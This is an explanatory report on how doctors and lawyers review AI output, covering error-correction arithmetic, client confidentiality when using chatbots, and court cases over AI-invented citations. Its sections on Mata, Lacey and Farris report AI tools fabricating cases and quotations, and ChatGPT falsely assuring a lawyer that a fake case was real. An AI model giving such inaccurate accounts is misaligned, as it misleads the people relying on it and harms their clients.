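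Doctors' detection rate can fall even when they read as carefully as before. In the trial of discharge summaries, doctors caught 55% of the two types of error combined. Suppose an update had stopped the model from making unsupported statements but had not changed its errors with abbreviations. Doctors reading just as carefully would then have caught 6 of 22 errors, or 27%. Their detection rate would have halved, even though the number of errors left in the records would have fallen from 20 to 16. As models improve, the remaining errors may well be mostly the kind that doctors find hard to see.

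The formula counts a misspelled medicine and a missed case of ketoacidosis as one error each, so a hospital should do the calculation separately for errors that could cause serious harm. It also does not account for reviewers making a draft worse.

### When the AI is more accurate than the doctor

That second assumption fails when a doctor changes a correct AI answer, and a more accurate AI gives her more chances to do so. Microsoft describes its diagnostic system MAI-DxO in *Building Medical Superintelligence* and published a study of it in *Science* in October 2026. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases,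 the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

In an earlier version of this comparison, King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that MAI-DxO solved up to 85% of the journal's cases, more than four times the physicians' rate. That result was easier to dismiss because the physicians, who got 19.9% right, had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, as The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out. The physicians in the 2026 study did better, but the gap was still very large. OpenAI's o3 model has also beaten doctors on hard cases. In a comparison included in an August 2026 Medical Economics overview, it put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians managed 15.9% on a subset of them.

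If a physician from Microsoft's study reviewed the system's diagnoses of the hard cases, she would be right 36% of the time by always using her own answer and 83% of the time by always accepting the system's. Her review would therefore improve on the system's accuracy only if she knew when to disagree. If her mistakes were unrelated to the system's and she always recognised which of them was right, she would correct 36% of its errors, or about 6 in every 100 cases, and reach 89%. Real doctors would gain less because nobody recognises the right answer every time, and less still if they tend to fail on the same cases as the AI.

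Doctors fell far short of this in an older trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked on up to six cases in an hour, half of them with a language model and half without. The doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it would probably have scored higher by copying its answers. Some may not have consulted it much, and others presumably read a better answer than their own and rejected it.

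This is the opposite of the mistake that Qazi's doctors made, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. Doctors who learn to distrust AI will reject more of its errors and more of its good advice. Which effect is larger depends on how often the AI is wrong. Allowing for reviewers' own mistakes, the formula becomes

remaining errors = error rate × (1 − correction rate) + (1 − error rate) × spoiling rate,

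where the correction rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer puts right, and the spoiling rate is the share of correct outputs that she makes wrong. Review reduces the number of errors only if she corrects more outputs than she spoils.

If the AI is right in 83 of 100 cases and a doctor corrects half of its 17 errors, she does more good than harm as long as she wrongly changes no more than 8 of the 83 correct answers. If the AI is wrong in only 2 of 100 cases and she corrects one, she does more good than harm only if she changes none of the 98 correct answers, and few people judge difficult cases that consistently.

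The German doctors' judgments of research abstracts give some idea of how demanding this is. They rejected 43% of the false abstracts and 23% of the true ones. At those rates, most of their rejections would be correct only if at least 35% of the abstracts were false, and in the experiment half were. If only 10% were false, then out of 1,000 abstracts the doctors would reject about 43 of the 100 false ones and about 200 of the 900 true ones, so most of the abstracts they rejected would be true. Their scepticism could still be worthwhile, because acting on a false claim may hurt a patient more than ignoring a true one.

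A doctor's correction is much more likely to help when she has information that the AI lacks. For example, she knows whether she examined the patient, and that knowledge stays just as useful as models get better at reasoning. Doctors in the discharge trial could use it to correct unsupported statements. In Microsoft's simulated cases, the system received accurate findings whenever it requested them. In a hospital, someone has to feel the abdomen and notice that the patient is playing down the pain, and if a finding is wrong, sound reasoning from it still produces a wrong diagnosis. When the doctor has the same information as the AI and merely disagrees, her correction may help or hurt, and with the best systems it is increasingly likely to hurt.

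In a South Korean study summarised by the urgent care journal JUCM, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases by hand and also edited AI drafts for them. On a five-point scale, the edited drafts scored higher than the handwritten notes for correctness (4.38 against 4.20) and completeness (4.23 against 4.03). But the unedited drafts scored higher still for completeness, at 4.34. The doctors may have cut details that another doctor would have wanted, or details that were irrelevant or untrue. The completeness score doesn't distinguish between these, so a hospital would have to check what its doctors delete as well as what they leave in.

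## What lawyers know about where client information goes

Lawyers have even more reason than GPs to know where their AI tools send information. If a client's papers reach the wrong company, the client loses some privacy, as a patient would, but may also lose the right to withhold those papers from the other side in a lawsuit. In surveys, many lawyers say they worry about confidentiality, and many say they use AI tools their firms have not approved. Judges have disagreed about the legal consequences of typing a legal problem into a chatbot.

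### Confidentiality and privilege

If a client tells her lawyer that she signed a contract without reading it, then with few exceptions he may not tell anyone else without her permission. His duty of confidentiality covers nearly everything he learns about her case, and his regulator can discipline him for breaking it.

Legal privilege is narrower. It lets a client keep conversations with a lawyer secret even when a court or an opponent wants to see them. In US federal courts, it covers communications between the two that are kept confidential and made to obtain or give legal advice. A client who shares such a communication with an outsider usually waives, or loses, the privilege.

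American courts also protect "work product", meaning material prepared for a lawsuit, such as a lawyer's notes on the weak points of the case. This protection is harder to lose, because showing the notes to an outsider normally waives it only if the opponent gets them or is likely to.

A lawyer who pastes a client's story into a chatbot could breach confidentiality even if no opponent hears of it. Whether the client also loses privilege may depend on who received the information and on what terms.

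### Three kinds of account

Lawyers mostly use consumer chatbots that anyone can sign up for, business AI accounts that a firm pays for, and legal research products that often run on another company's model. The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that many vendors offer public and enterprise versions of the same tool, and that the data terms can differ significantly between them. The table shows typical differences.

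| | Consumer chatbot | Business account | Legal research product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on what the lawyer enters | Often allowed, depending on the plan and settings | Usually ruled out | Depends on the contract |
| Retention | The vendor's standard policy applies | The firm usually has more control | Depends on the contract, and perhaps on the company that supplies the model |
| Access by the vendor's staff | The vendor's standard policy applies | Usually more restricted | May extend to the firm's own files if the product searches them |

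A product built for lawyers can receive more of a client's information than a consumer chatbot does. One legal technology company told researchers in 2025 that law firms had given it access to their document systems, which helped it improve its search for contract clauses. It might keep snippets of the contracts on its own servers, though these did not usually identify anyone. A lawyer who used a consumer chatbot only to polish a standard letter would disclose much less.

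### What Formal Opinion 512 requires

In July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA), the largest organisation of US lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512 on what lawyers should know about such products. The opinion is advisory, because each state makes the rules for its own lawyers. It covers competence, confidentiality, communication with clients, supervision, fees and the accuracy of court filings.

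To be competent, a lawyer must have a "reasonable understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of any AI tool she uses (quoted in Heidrick, 2026, *AI Adoption Is Outpacing How Firms Manage It*). She doesn't have to become an expert and can draw on someone else's expertise, but she has to keep up as the tools change.

Before a lawyer enters client information into a tool, the opinion requires her to assess how likely other people are to see it. This includes people inside her own firm, such as a colleague who acts for a competitor of the client. As a baseline, she should read and understand the tool's terms of use, privacy policy and related contract terms to learn who has access to what she enters. Or she can consult a colleague or outside expert who has analysed them. She may also need an IT or cybersecurity specialist to explain what the terms mean in practice.

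A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before she enters information about the case into a "self-learning" tool, which learns from what users enter and might later reveal it to someone else. She has to explain why she wants to use the tool, how it would help, what information she would disclose and how others could use that information against the client. A general sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. She doesn't need consent if she uses the tool only to generate ideas and enters nothing about the case.

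She must also tell clients how she used AI if they ask, and consult them if its output will influence a significant decision in the case. She can charge for the time she spends using the tool and checking its output, but generally not for learning a tool she will use for many clients. Lawyers who manage others must set clear policies on AI and make sure staff receive training.

Many firms seem to be far from meeting these standards. Heidrick's employer, the legal software company 8am, surveyed more than 1,300 legal professionals for its 2026 report. Of these, 69% used general-purpose AI tools for work, up from 31% a year earlier. But 54% of firms had no structured AI training, and only 9% had a written policy that they actively enforced. These figures don't measure how many lawyers had read the terms of the tools they used, because a lawyer could read them carefully without any training,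 or leave them to the IT department even at a firm with a strict policy.

### What lawyers say they enter

In a 2025 study, 28 members of the Luxembourg Bar Association completed an anonymous online questionnaire about what they did with client data, which AI tools they used, how the tools affected their duties of competence and confidentiality, and whether those duties should change. Fifteen used ChatGPT, and seven had received training on generative AI.

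Of the 28 lawyers, 22 thought that processing confidential client data through generative AI compromised confidentiality, and 26 said they did not enter such data. Some explained that they did not know how the systems worked or what happened to the data. That is a sensible reason to keep client information out of a chatbot, and a lawyer who really enters none has little need to know how long the vendor would store such data.

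However, this approach works only if lawyers recognise client information. One respondent believed that confidentiality was intact as long as the prompt contained no personal data. Under the Luxembourg Bar's rules, any information about a client's case is confidential, so deleting the client's name is not enough. A description of an unannounced merger, for instance, could seriously harm a client without naming anyone.

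Twenty-two lawyers also said they followed no legal or regulatory requirements when processing client data through AI. The researchers considered this inconsistent with the lawyers' worries about confidentiality. But nearly all of the lawyers said they entered no client data, so they may have thought the requirements didn't apply.

The researchers also interviewed representatives of two law firms and two legal technology companies. Both firms reviewed new vendors' security before signing a contract. But when the researchers asked whether lawyers should tell clients about their use of AI, neither firm mentioned that Luxembourg's rules require the client's agreement before a lawyer discloses confidential information to others. One firm said elsewhere that it sometimes relied on client consent. The other wanted clearer rules because every law firm now uses cloud software, and it considered sharing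 client information with the software's providers a "grey zone".

Only 28 lawyers volunteered, so each accounts for almost four percentage points, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. The questionnaire recorded what they believed about data flow but didn't check whether they were right, so only an obvious mistake, such as the one about personal data, shows a gap in knowledge.

Lawyers in the United Kingdom reported riskier behaviour in a 2026 survey of 200 legal professionals, which the research firm Censuswide ran for Access Legal, a company that sells legal software. According to Today's Family Lawyer's *Survey reveals widespread use of unauthorised and open source AI*, 59% had used unapproved AI applications, such as the free version of ChatGPT, for client work, including 71% of paralegals and 57% of solicitors.

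It is not entirely clear which group the 59% is a share of. Access Legal's *Unapproved AI use in UK law firms exposed after landmark ruling* describes the group as fee earners, meaning solicitors, legal executives and paralegals. The survey also covered 100 managing directors and practice managers. If they were among the 200, the 59% comes from about 100 people and could be off by ten points by chance alone.

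The survey does not show that 59% breached confidentiality, although the headline in Today's Family Lawyer implies it. "Client work" could include asking ChatGPT to explain a tax rule without mentioning the client. An unapproved tool could also be a well-protected business account that the firm had not got round to approving. Access Legal attributes the use of unapproved tools to workload and a lack of approved ones. This is plausible, but the company benefits if firms buy more legal software.

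Of the 100 managers, 68% said they had full visibility of AI use at their firm and faced "zero risk" of unapproved use. If firms were of equal size and 68% of them had no unapproved use, at most 32% of fee earners could have used unapproved tools, but the survey found that 59% had. Unless the managers came from very different firms than the fee earners, at least a quarter of the 100 managers must have been wrong.

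### The British tribunal and "open source" tools

Zubair Rasheed, the solicitor responsible for compliance at his firm, was one such manager. He told the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals in the United Kingdom, that his staff had no means of using AI. The judges replied that anyone with access to Google has access to AI. They had called the hearing because of invented citations. Their decision, *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), also covers the case of another immigration adviser, Tahir Mohammed. Lawyers usually call it *Munir*, after Rasheed's client.

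Mohammed told the judges that he had pasted draft emails to clients into ChatGPT to improve them and had uploaded Home Office decision letters for it to summarise. He said he now realised that this was a data breach and would inform his clients and regulators. He had learned about the risks of AI only after the tribunal asked him to explain a false citation. Until then, he had apparently seen no problem with sending decisions on people's immigration cases to an outside company.

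The judges said uploading confidential documents to "an open-source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places them "on the internet in the public domain". They said this breaches confidentiality, waives privilege and might justify a referral to the solicitors' regulator. They recommended "closed source" tools such as Microsoft Copilot for summarising documents.

This description of where the data goes is wrong. Software is open source if anyone may inspect and reuse its code, and ChatGPT is not. The judges probably meant that it is open to the public. A document uploaded to ChatGPT goes to the vendor's servers, where the vendor may keep it, read it or train on it, but other people cannot simply look it up on the internet. In *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, written for fellow barristers, Fields argues that lawyers should read the decision differently in light of what actually happens to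 an uploaded document.

The mistake matters because the judges sorted tools by brand, though ChatGPT has business versions and Copilot has a consumer version. A solicitor who followed the tribunal's wording might put client letters into a free Copilot account and avoid a ChatGPT account whose contract protects the letters better. The judges were still right to be concerned that Mohammed gave clients' information to a company without their permission, which can breach confidentiality even if nobody else ever sees it.

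DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, says this was the first time an English court or tribunal had addressed the question directly. But the judges did not have to decide whether any client had lost privilege, and no opponent was asking for the documents, so a later court could well disagree. Commentary has made the decision sound firmer than it is. Access Legal, for example, said that using such tools "permanently waives" privilege, although the word "permanently" does not appear in the judgment.

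The tribunal issued the decision on 17 November 2025, but most lawyers did not see it until 2026. According to the Law Gazette, the tribunal published it on 19 February that year.

### A defendant's conversations with Claude

Two days earlier, a federal judge in New York had explained why a defendant could not keep his conversations with a chatbot from prosecutors. The defendant, Bradley Heppner, was a former executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, he had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work out possible defences. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording these conversations. Heppner was not a lawyer, and his lawyers had not told him to use Claude.

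Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, held that privilege did not cover the documents. They were not communications between a client and his lawyer, because Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff thought this alone settled the matter. He also found that the conversations were not confidential. Under Anthropic's privacy policy of February 2025, as he read it, the company collected what users typed, used it to train Claude and could disclose it to third parties, including regulators. Finally, he found that Heppner had not used Claude to get legal advice from it, but he considered this a closer call because Heppner's lawyers said their client had planned to discuss the results with them.

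The documents were not work product either, because Heppner made them on his own initiative and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy. Sharing them with his lawyers later did not change this.

Heppner had apparently typed in some information from his lawyers. In a footnote that should worry lawyers more than the rest of the decision, Rakoff wrote that even if that information had been privileged, Heppner waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. A lawyer who pasted the same advice into the same consumer account might face the same argument. But Rakoff did not decide that case, and he suggested that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists other questions he left open, including what would happen if the lawyer had used the tool, the tool had not been public, or the vendor's privacy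 policy had been different.

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and warn that it threatens the access to legal services that AI can provide. They point out that under its reasoning, a defendant who used an AI translator could lose privilege. Rakoff's reading of the privacy policy seems too broad. Email companies also store messages and may have to hand them to the authorities, yet lawyers and clients have long used email without giving up privilege. The provider's permission to train on conversations is a better reason to treat a consumer chatbot differently from email, and many business accounts do not include that permission.

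Other federal judges have been more protective, as Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker Of Court Rulings On Legal Privilege And Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) shows. On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a Michigan court ruled in *Warner v. Gilbarco* that a woman representing herself did not have to hand over material about her use of ChatGPT. The court held that the material was her work product and that she had not waived the protection, because ChatGPT is a tool and not a person, even if it has administrators "somewhere in the background". On 30 March, a Colorado court agreed in *Morgan v. V2X* that a vendor's storage of such material does not automatically waive the protection, but it ordered the plaintiff to disclose which AI tool he had used.

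These rulings conflict on a narrower point than the title of Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* (2026) suggests. The Michigan and Colorado courts both ruled on work-product protection, which a person loses only by exposing the material to an opponent, whereas Rakoff's findings about confidentiality concerned privilege. The plaintiffs in Michigan and Colorado also had no lawyers and were preparing their own cases, while Heppner had lawyers but acted without them. The courts do differ in how they see the vendor. Rakoff treated Anthropic as an outside party that had received confidential information, and the Michigan court treated ChatGPT more like a word processor.

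None of these people was a lawyer, so none of the three rulings directly settles whether a lawyer's own use of a chatbot could make a client lose privilege.

### Whether a small practice could find out

A lawyer who practises alone could do much of what Opinion 512 requires. She can check which plan she is on in a minute, and she can read the terms in an evening to find out whether the vendor may train on what she enters. She would have to repeat this whenever the terms changed, as a GP using Heidi would. The opinion also lets her rely on somebody else who has read the terms, so a bar association could analyse the most popular products for all its members.

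A lawyer at a small firm cannot find out whether an AI vendor keeps its promises about client information. A large firm can send the vendor a security questionnaire and negotiate the contract, but a small firm usually has to accept the standard terms. It may not even have a paid account, since Gatehouse Chambers reports that many smaller firms with fewer resources have resorted to free online tools.

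A business account changes little about this, as a recent case in Kansas shows. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a trademark dispute between Airbnb and Alan Tillman, who represented himself. A court order required each side to certify certain safeguards in writing before submitting the other's confidential files to an AI tool, including that it could delete all of the information from the tool. Tillman certified nothing, but gave OpenAI's Codex, an AI agent that works with files on the user's computer, access to a folder containing Airbnb's documents.

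Tillman argued that he hadn't uploaded anything, because the files were on his own hard drive. But this kind of agent normally sends what it reads to the vendor's servers, where the model runs. On 2 December 2026, Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that giving the agent access amounted to submitting the files. She barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to pay some of the company's legal costs.

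Tillman had a ChatGPT account at the Business level or above throughout the case. He said he could erase the files on his own machine but "cannot independently certify the operation of provider-controlled retention or backup systems". A solo lawyer would have been in the same position. She could have quoted the vendor's contract to Airbnb, but her certificate would then have relied on the vendor's own assurances.

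So a small practice can meet the opinion's standard if a "reasonable understanding" means knowing what the vendor has promised. The consent rule is harder to meet, because the lawyer must tell the client specifically how others might come to use the information, and she can't learn that from a privacy policy that permits disclosure to "third parties". She can avoid the problem by choosing an account under which the vendor does not train on her clients' information. She can also avoid it by entering no client information, but then she cannot use AI for much of the work where it would save her the most time, such as summarising a client's decision letter.

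## Lawyers who filed citations invented by AI

American courts have dealt with hundreds of filings in which lawyers relied on cases or quotations that AI had apparently invented, even though a lawyer can usually find out in a few minutes whether a case exists. Some of these lawyers didn't know that AI could do this, while others had read warnings and still filed text that nobody had checked.

### How a language model invents a case

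A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which text is likely to come next. Legal citations follow a strict pattern of two names, a volume number, an abbreviation for the series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. A model trained on many thousands of citations can produce a correctly formatted citation to a case that doesn't exist, because predicting text doesn't involve checking whether the case is real.

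In 2023, ChatGPT invented a case called "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". It had a properly formatted citation and named a panel of three real federal judges, although one of them sat on a different court. Judge Castel found in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) that the page reference and docket number belonged to other cases. The text of the opinion was much less convincing, because it began as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese and turned into a claim by Anish Varghese, who had been denied boarding on an overbooked flight.

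Legal research products reduce the problem by first searching a database of real cases and adding passages that seem relevant to the model's input. The model writes its answer from those passages, so it relies less on memory for case names, and the product can look up each name in the database. But the search may return the wrong cases, and because the model is still predicting text, it may misread the right ones or put its own paraphrase in quotation marks.

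Ordinary software can check whether a case exists and whether a quotation appears in it. Checking whether the case supports a lawyer's argument is harder to automate, and the lawyer normally has to read the case to find out.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. So he tried ChatGPT, which he had heard about from the press and his family. He assumed it was "like a super search engine". He asked it to argue that the deadline did not apply, and then to "show me more cases".

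Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca read it for style and grammar but didn't look up any of the cases. He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted his research.

Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases, and the court ordered LoDuca to supply copies. LoDuca left this to Schwartz, who collected excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Schwartz had searched unsuccessfully for the full *Varghese* decision. He testified that he thought, "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed." He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it answered yes.

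Castel did not believe that it took Schwartz until May, when the court threatened sanctions, to realize that ChatGPT could invent several cases. He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and he imposed a $5,000 penalty. If they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca's reply, he wrote, the record "would look quite different". Ignorance can explain the first filing, but Schwartz had good reason to suspect that the cases were fake by the time the lawyers submitted the excerpts.

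The case received wide publicity. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the programmer Willison (2025) recalled suspecting at the time that the story would keep many lawyers from making the same mistake, a view he now called naive. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, made almost exactly Schwartz's mistake. According to the French lawyer Damien Charlotin's database of such decisions, Cohen believed that Google's chatbot Bard was a "super-charged search engine". He gave his own lawyer three invented cases, and the lawyer filed them. Cohen had lost his licence by then and was the client, and the two men had misunderstood which of them would check the cases.

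### Lacey v. State Farm

Jacquelyn Lacey was suing her insurer with lawyers from two firms, Ellis George and the much larger K&L Gates. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) published the lawyers' sworn statements, which show how the citations passed from one lawyer to the next.

Trent Copeland, the most senior lawyer on the team, was busy preparing for a trial. He used CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI, both made for lawyers, and Google's chatbot Gemini to write an outline for a brief. On 9 April 2025 he emailed the outline to K&L Gates without saying that he had used AI.

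Keian Vahedy, an associate at K&L Gates, wrote the draft. He verified the cases he had found himself but not those from the outline. He had once worked at Ellis George and believed its lawyers had already checked them. His colleague Ryan Keech, a partner, read the draft for strategy and presumed Ellis George would check the citations before filing, while Copeland assumed somebody had already checked them.

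About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Michael Wilner, a retired judge who was handling the dispute for the court, noticed two problems and emailed the lawyers. They dealt with those two and refiled the brief without mentioning AI, leaving about six AI errors in it. Wilner ordered the firms to pay $31,100 and denied the document requests the brief was meant to support, so Lacey lost that dispute through no fault of her own.

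K&L Gates had blocked access to CoCounsel for lawyers who had not completed its training, and neither Vahedy nor Keech could use it. The restriction did not keep out AI output that arrived by email from another firm. Copeland had read the California bar's guidance on AI and knew he had a duty to check his sources.

Copeland could not say whether one of the tools had returned false information or he had made mistakes in copying from it. Since he had also used Gemini, the case doesn't prove that CoCounsel or Westlaw invented anything. Checking the citations was practical, since Copeland, Keech and Vahedy each went through every one within three days after Wilner demanded an explanation.

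### Two English cases

*Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025) covers two cases that the High Court in London decided together. In one, Frederick Ayinde had sued his council for failing to provide temporary housing. His barrister, Sarah Forey, cited five cases that did not exist. Haringey Law Centre, the charity that had hired her, did not normally check barristers' citations, because it had never occurred to its staff that a barrister would rely on fake cases.

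When the council's lawyer couldn't find the cases, the law centre repeatedly asked Forey for copies. It never received them, but it still sent the council a reply she had drafted, which referred to "cosmetic errors". Forey denied that she had used AI for her research, though she later said she might have read AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. The court concluded that either she had deliberately cited fake cases, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. It did not decide which, so *Ayinde* is weaker evidence about AI than its fame suggests.

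In the other case, Hamad Al-Haroun was suing a bank for £89.4 million and had looked for legal authorities himself, using public AI tools among other sources. His solicitor, Abid Hussain, relied on these authorities without checking them. Of the 45 citations before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and one of these was supposedly a decision by the judge who was reading it. Sharp took this as a sign that Hussain had not known the cases were fake, because a deliberate deception of that kind was bound to fail. A barrister had also seen the papers and advised against the application, but apparently did not mention the fake cases.

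The Solicitors Regulation Authority had already warned in 2023 that language models "do not have a concept of 'reality'" and can produce highly plausible but incorrect results. Sharp concluded that such guidance was not enough on its own and called on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures. She also doubted a tax tribunal's suggestion that lawyers could reduce the risk by telling the AI not to answer when unsure. In her view, the critical safeguard was to check the output against an authoritative source, and the National Archives publishes court judgments online for free.

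### United States v. Farris

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) leaves much less doubt about the tool. Steven Howe, a lawyer with a 40-year career, was representing John Farris at public expense in an appeal against his prison sentence. A member of Howe's staff uploaded court documents to CoCounsel, which drafted the brief, and Howe then worked on it for six hours. The judges became suspicious when they saw that the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

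All the authorities that the judges queried were real, but the brief attributed three fake quotations to them. It also stated that the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. Checking that the cases existed would not have revealed these errors. Howe needed to open the cases, which he evidently did not do in his six hours of editing.

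Howe said he was not familiar with the program and admitted he had not verified its draft. The Sixth Circuit replied that lawyers should know how a tool can produce inaccuracies, even when the tool comes from "trusted legal technology providers". The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal and sent its opinion to the bodies that could discipline him. It also removed him from the case, so Farris had to wait while a new lawyer started again.

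### Which failures better understanding could prevent

The lawyers in these cases failed in four ways, and some of them in more than one.

| Failure | Who | Would knowing more about AI have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know that the tool invents cases | Schwartz at first, Cohen | Yes |
| Trusted a product made for lawyers | Probably Howe | Yes, if they had known how that product fails |
| Relied on somebody else's work or check | LoDuca, Vahedy, Keech, the law centre, Abid Hussain | Only a little |
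| Knew of the risk and did not act on it | Copeland, Schwartz later on | No |

Ignorance is the easiest of these to fix. Schwartz probably would not have filed the cases if someone had told him that ChatGPT can invent citations. A warning might also have stopped Tahir Mohammed, the immigration adviser in *Munir*.

A lawyer who knows that chatbots invent cases may still trust a specialist product because it has a real database. To avoid Howe's mistake, she would also have to know that such a product can attach an invented quotation to a genuine case. Howe did not say that he trusted CoCounsel because of who made it, so this explanation is partly a guess. It is also partly a guess for an Australian lawyer in Charlotin's database, who gave a court a list of authorities from an AI module in his practice software, LEAP, without verifying it. His regulator later barred him from running his own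 practice and put him under supervision for two years.

A course on AI would have done little to help Vahedy, because he did not know that the outline came from AI. LoDuca could have discovered the problem by looking up the cases, without knowing anything about ChatGPT. Firms can address this failure by requiring whoever files a brief to open every case it cites, regardless of who found it. However, courts do not always punish the last person to handle a brief. In a Delaware case reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. The third said he had received the brief at the last minute.

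Copeland already understood what guidance is supposed to teach. Better knowledge can't do much about the problems he did have, which were that he lacked time and nobody had made it clear who was responsible for the check.

### Accuracy claims and tests

When LexisNexis launched its AI research tool in 2023, it advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. *Hallucination-Free?*, a study by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale, tested this claim. It found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and CoCounsel, hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4, a general-purpose model without a legal database, hallucinated more often. The Sixth Circuit cited the study in *Farris*.

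The claim and the result conflict less than they seem to. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it. A tool could therefore link only to real cases and still do badly in the test. Some of the test questions also contained false premises, which may be less common in lawyers' own questions. The products date from 2024 and the vendors have changed them since, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a lawyer would buy today.

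Court records provide more recent evidence, though they can't replace a test. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data for AI tools, reviewed the 587 American entries in Charlotin's database that involve lawyers. In 466 of them, the tool is unidentified or the use of AI is only implied. Of the 117 that name a tool, about 57 name ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers.

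Nobody knows how often lawyers use legal products or ChatGPT, so these figures don't show that the legal products are safer. A product named in a case also may not have caused the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the lawyer listed two legal research services among her sources, but the court did not establish where the errors came from. Still, Howe's admission in *Farris* is a reason for lawyers not to assume that a legal database rules out invented quotations.

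A lawyer would need to check the citations even from a very accurate product. If a vendor truthfully advertised that 99% of its product's citations were correct, and errors were independent of each other, a brief with 27 citations, like the one in *Lacey*, would still have a 24% chance (1 − 0.99²⁷) of containing at least one error.

### What the case counts show

On 10 October 2026, Charlotin's database listed 2,184 decisions worldwide, 1,492 of them from the United States. By Vaquill's count, 587 of the American decisions (about 39%) involved lawyers and 885 involved people representing themselves. Most of the rest involved others, such as expert witnesses. In early June, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reported a similar share for lawyers, about 40% of 1,058 American cases.

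The database has 4 such American decisions involving lawyers from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to October. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the total at 239. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) checked that figure against the database and found it credible. By October the total had more than doubled.

Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Only 116 of the 587 entries record a professional sanction. The coding also contains some mistakes. Of the 117 American cases involving lawyers that Stanford CIS (2025) extracted, two involved people representing themselves and one was a duplicate. Errors on that scale would hardly affect the trend.

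The counts cannot show how often lawyers who use AI file invented citations. That would require knowing how many filings lawyers prepare with AI and how many invented citations go unnoticed. A count could rise because lawyers have become more careless, because more of them use AI, or because judges have started to look for fakes.

A hypothetical example shows how the count could mislead. If American lawyers had filed one million AI-assisted documents in 2025, the 207 decisions would be about one for every 4,800 documents. If they had filed three million by October 2026, the 361 decisions would be about one for every 8,300. The count would have risen by 74% while the rate fell by more than 40%. For the same reason, the larger number of self-represented people does not show that they check less carefully than lawyers do.

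Invented citations in court filings can be discovered because opposing lawyers have good reason to look up the cases in a brief, and judges often do so too. No opposing lawyer or judge checks a lawyer's letter of advice to her client, so an invented case there may never be recorded in a database.

### Why worried lawyers still file invented cases

By 2026 most lawyers seem to know about the danger. LexisNexis's *Scaling up: The AI-dependent lawyer* (2026) reports a mid-2026 survey of 543 legal professionals in the United Kingdom, in which 83% were concerned about fabricated or inaccurate output, up from 57% at the start of 2024. Over the same period AI became routine, and 94% now used it, most commonly for legal research (69%).

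LexisNexis found that 81% of the people it surveyed felt more comfortable with AI grounded in legal sources. It sells AI tools based on its own legal sources, so it benefits from this finding, and it does not explain how it chose the people it surveyed. Their comfort may be reasonable, because searching a database reduces errors. But it would be a problem if it led lawyers to check less, since Howe's tool was also grounded in legal sources.

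The survey and the rising case count are compatible. The United States has more than a million lawyers, so a few hundred decisions could all come from the minority who are not worried. Concern may also have led lawyers to catch many false citations before filing, and those would not appear in the database.

Still, Copeland's case shows that a lawyer can know about the danger and fail to check anyway. A lawyer who worries about AI in general may not suspect a particular paragraph, especially one from a respected colleague. Doctors in the experiments on automation bias also accepted faulty advice after 20 hours of training. Checking also takes time, which gives busy lawyers the same reason to skim as busy doctors. One in-house lawyer told LexisNexis that reviewing AI output can take as long as drafting the document oneself.

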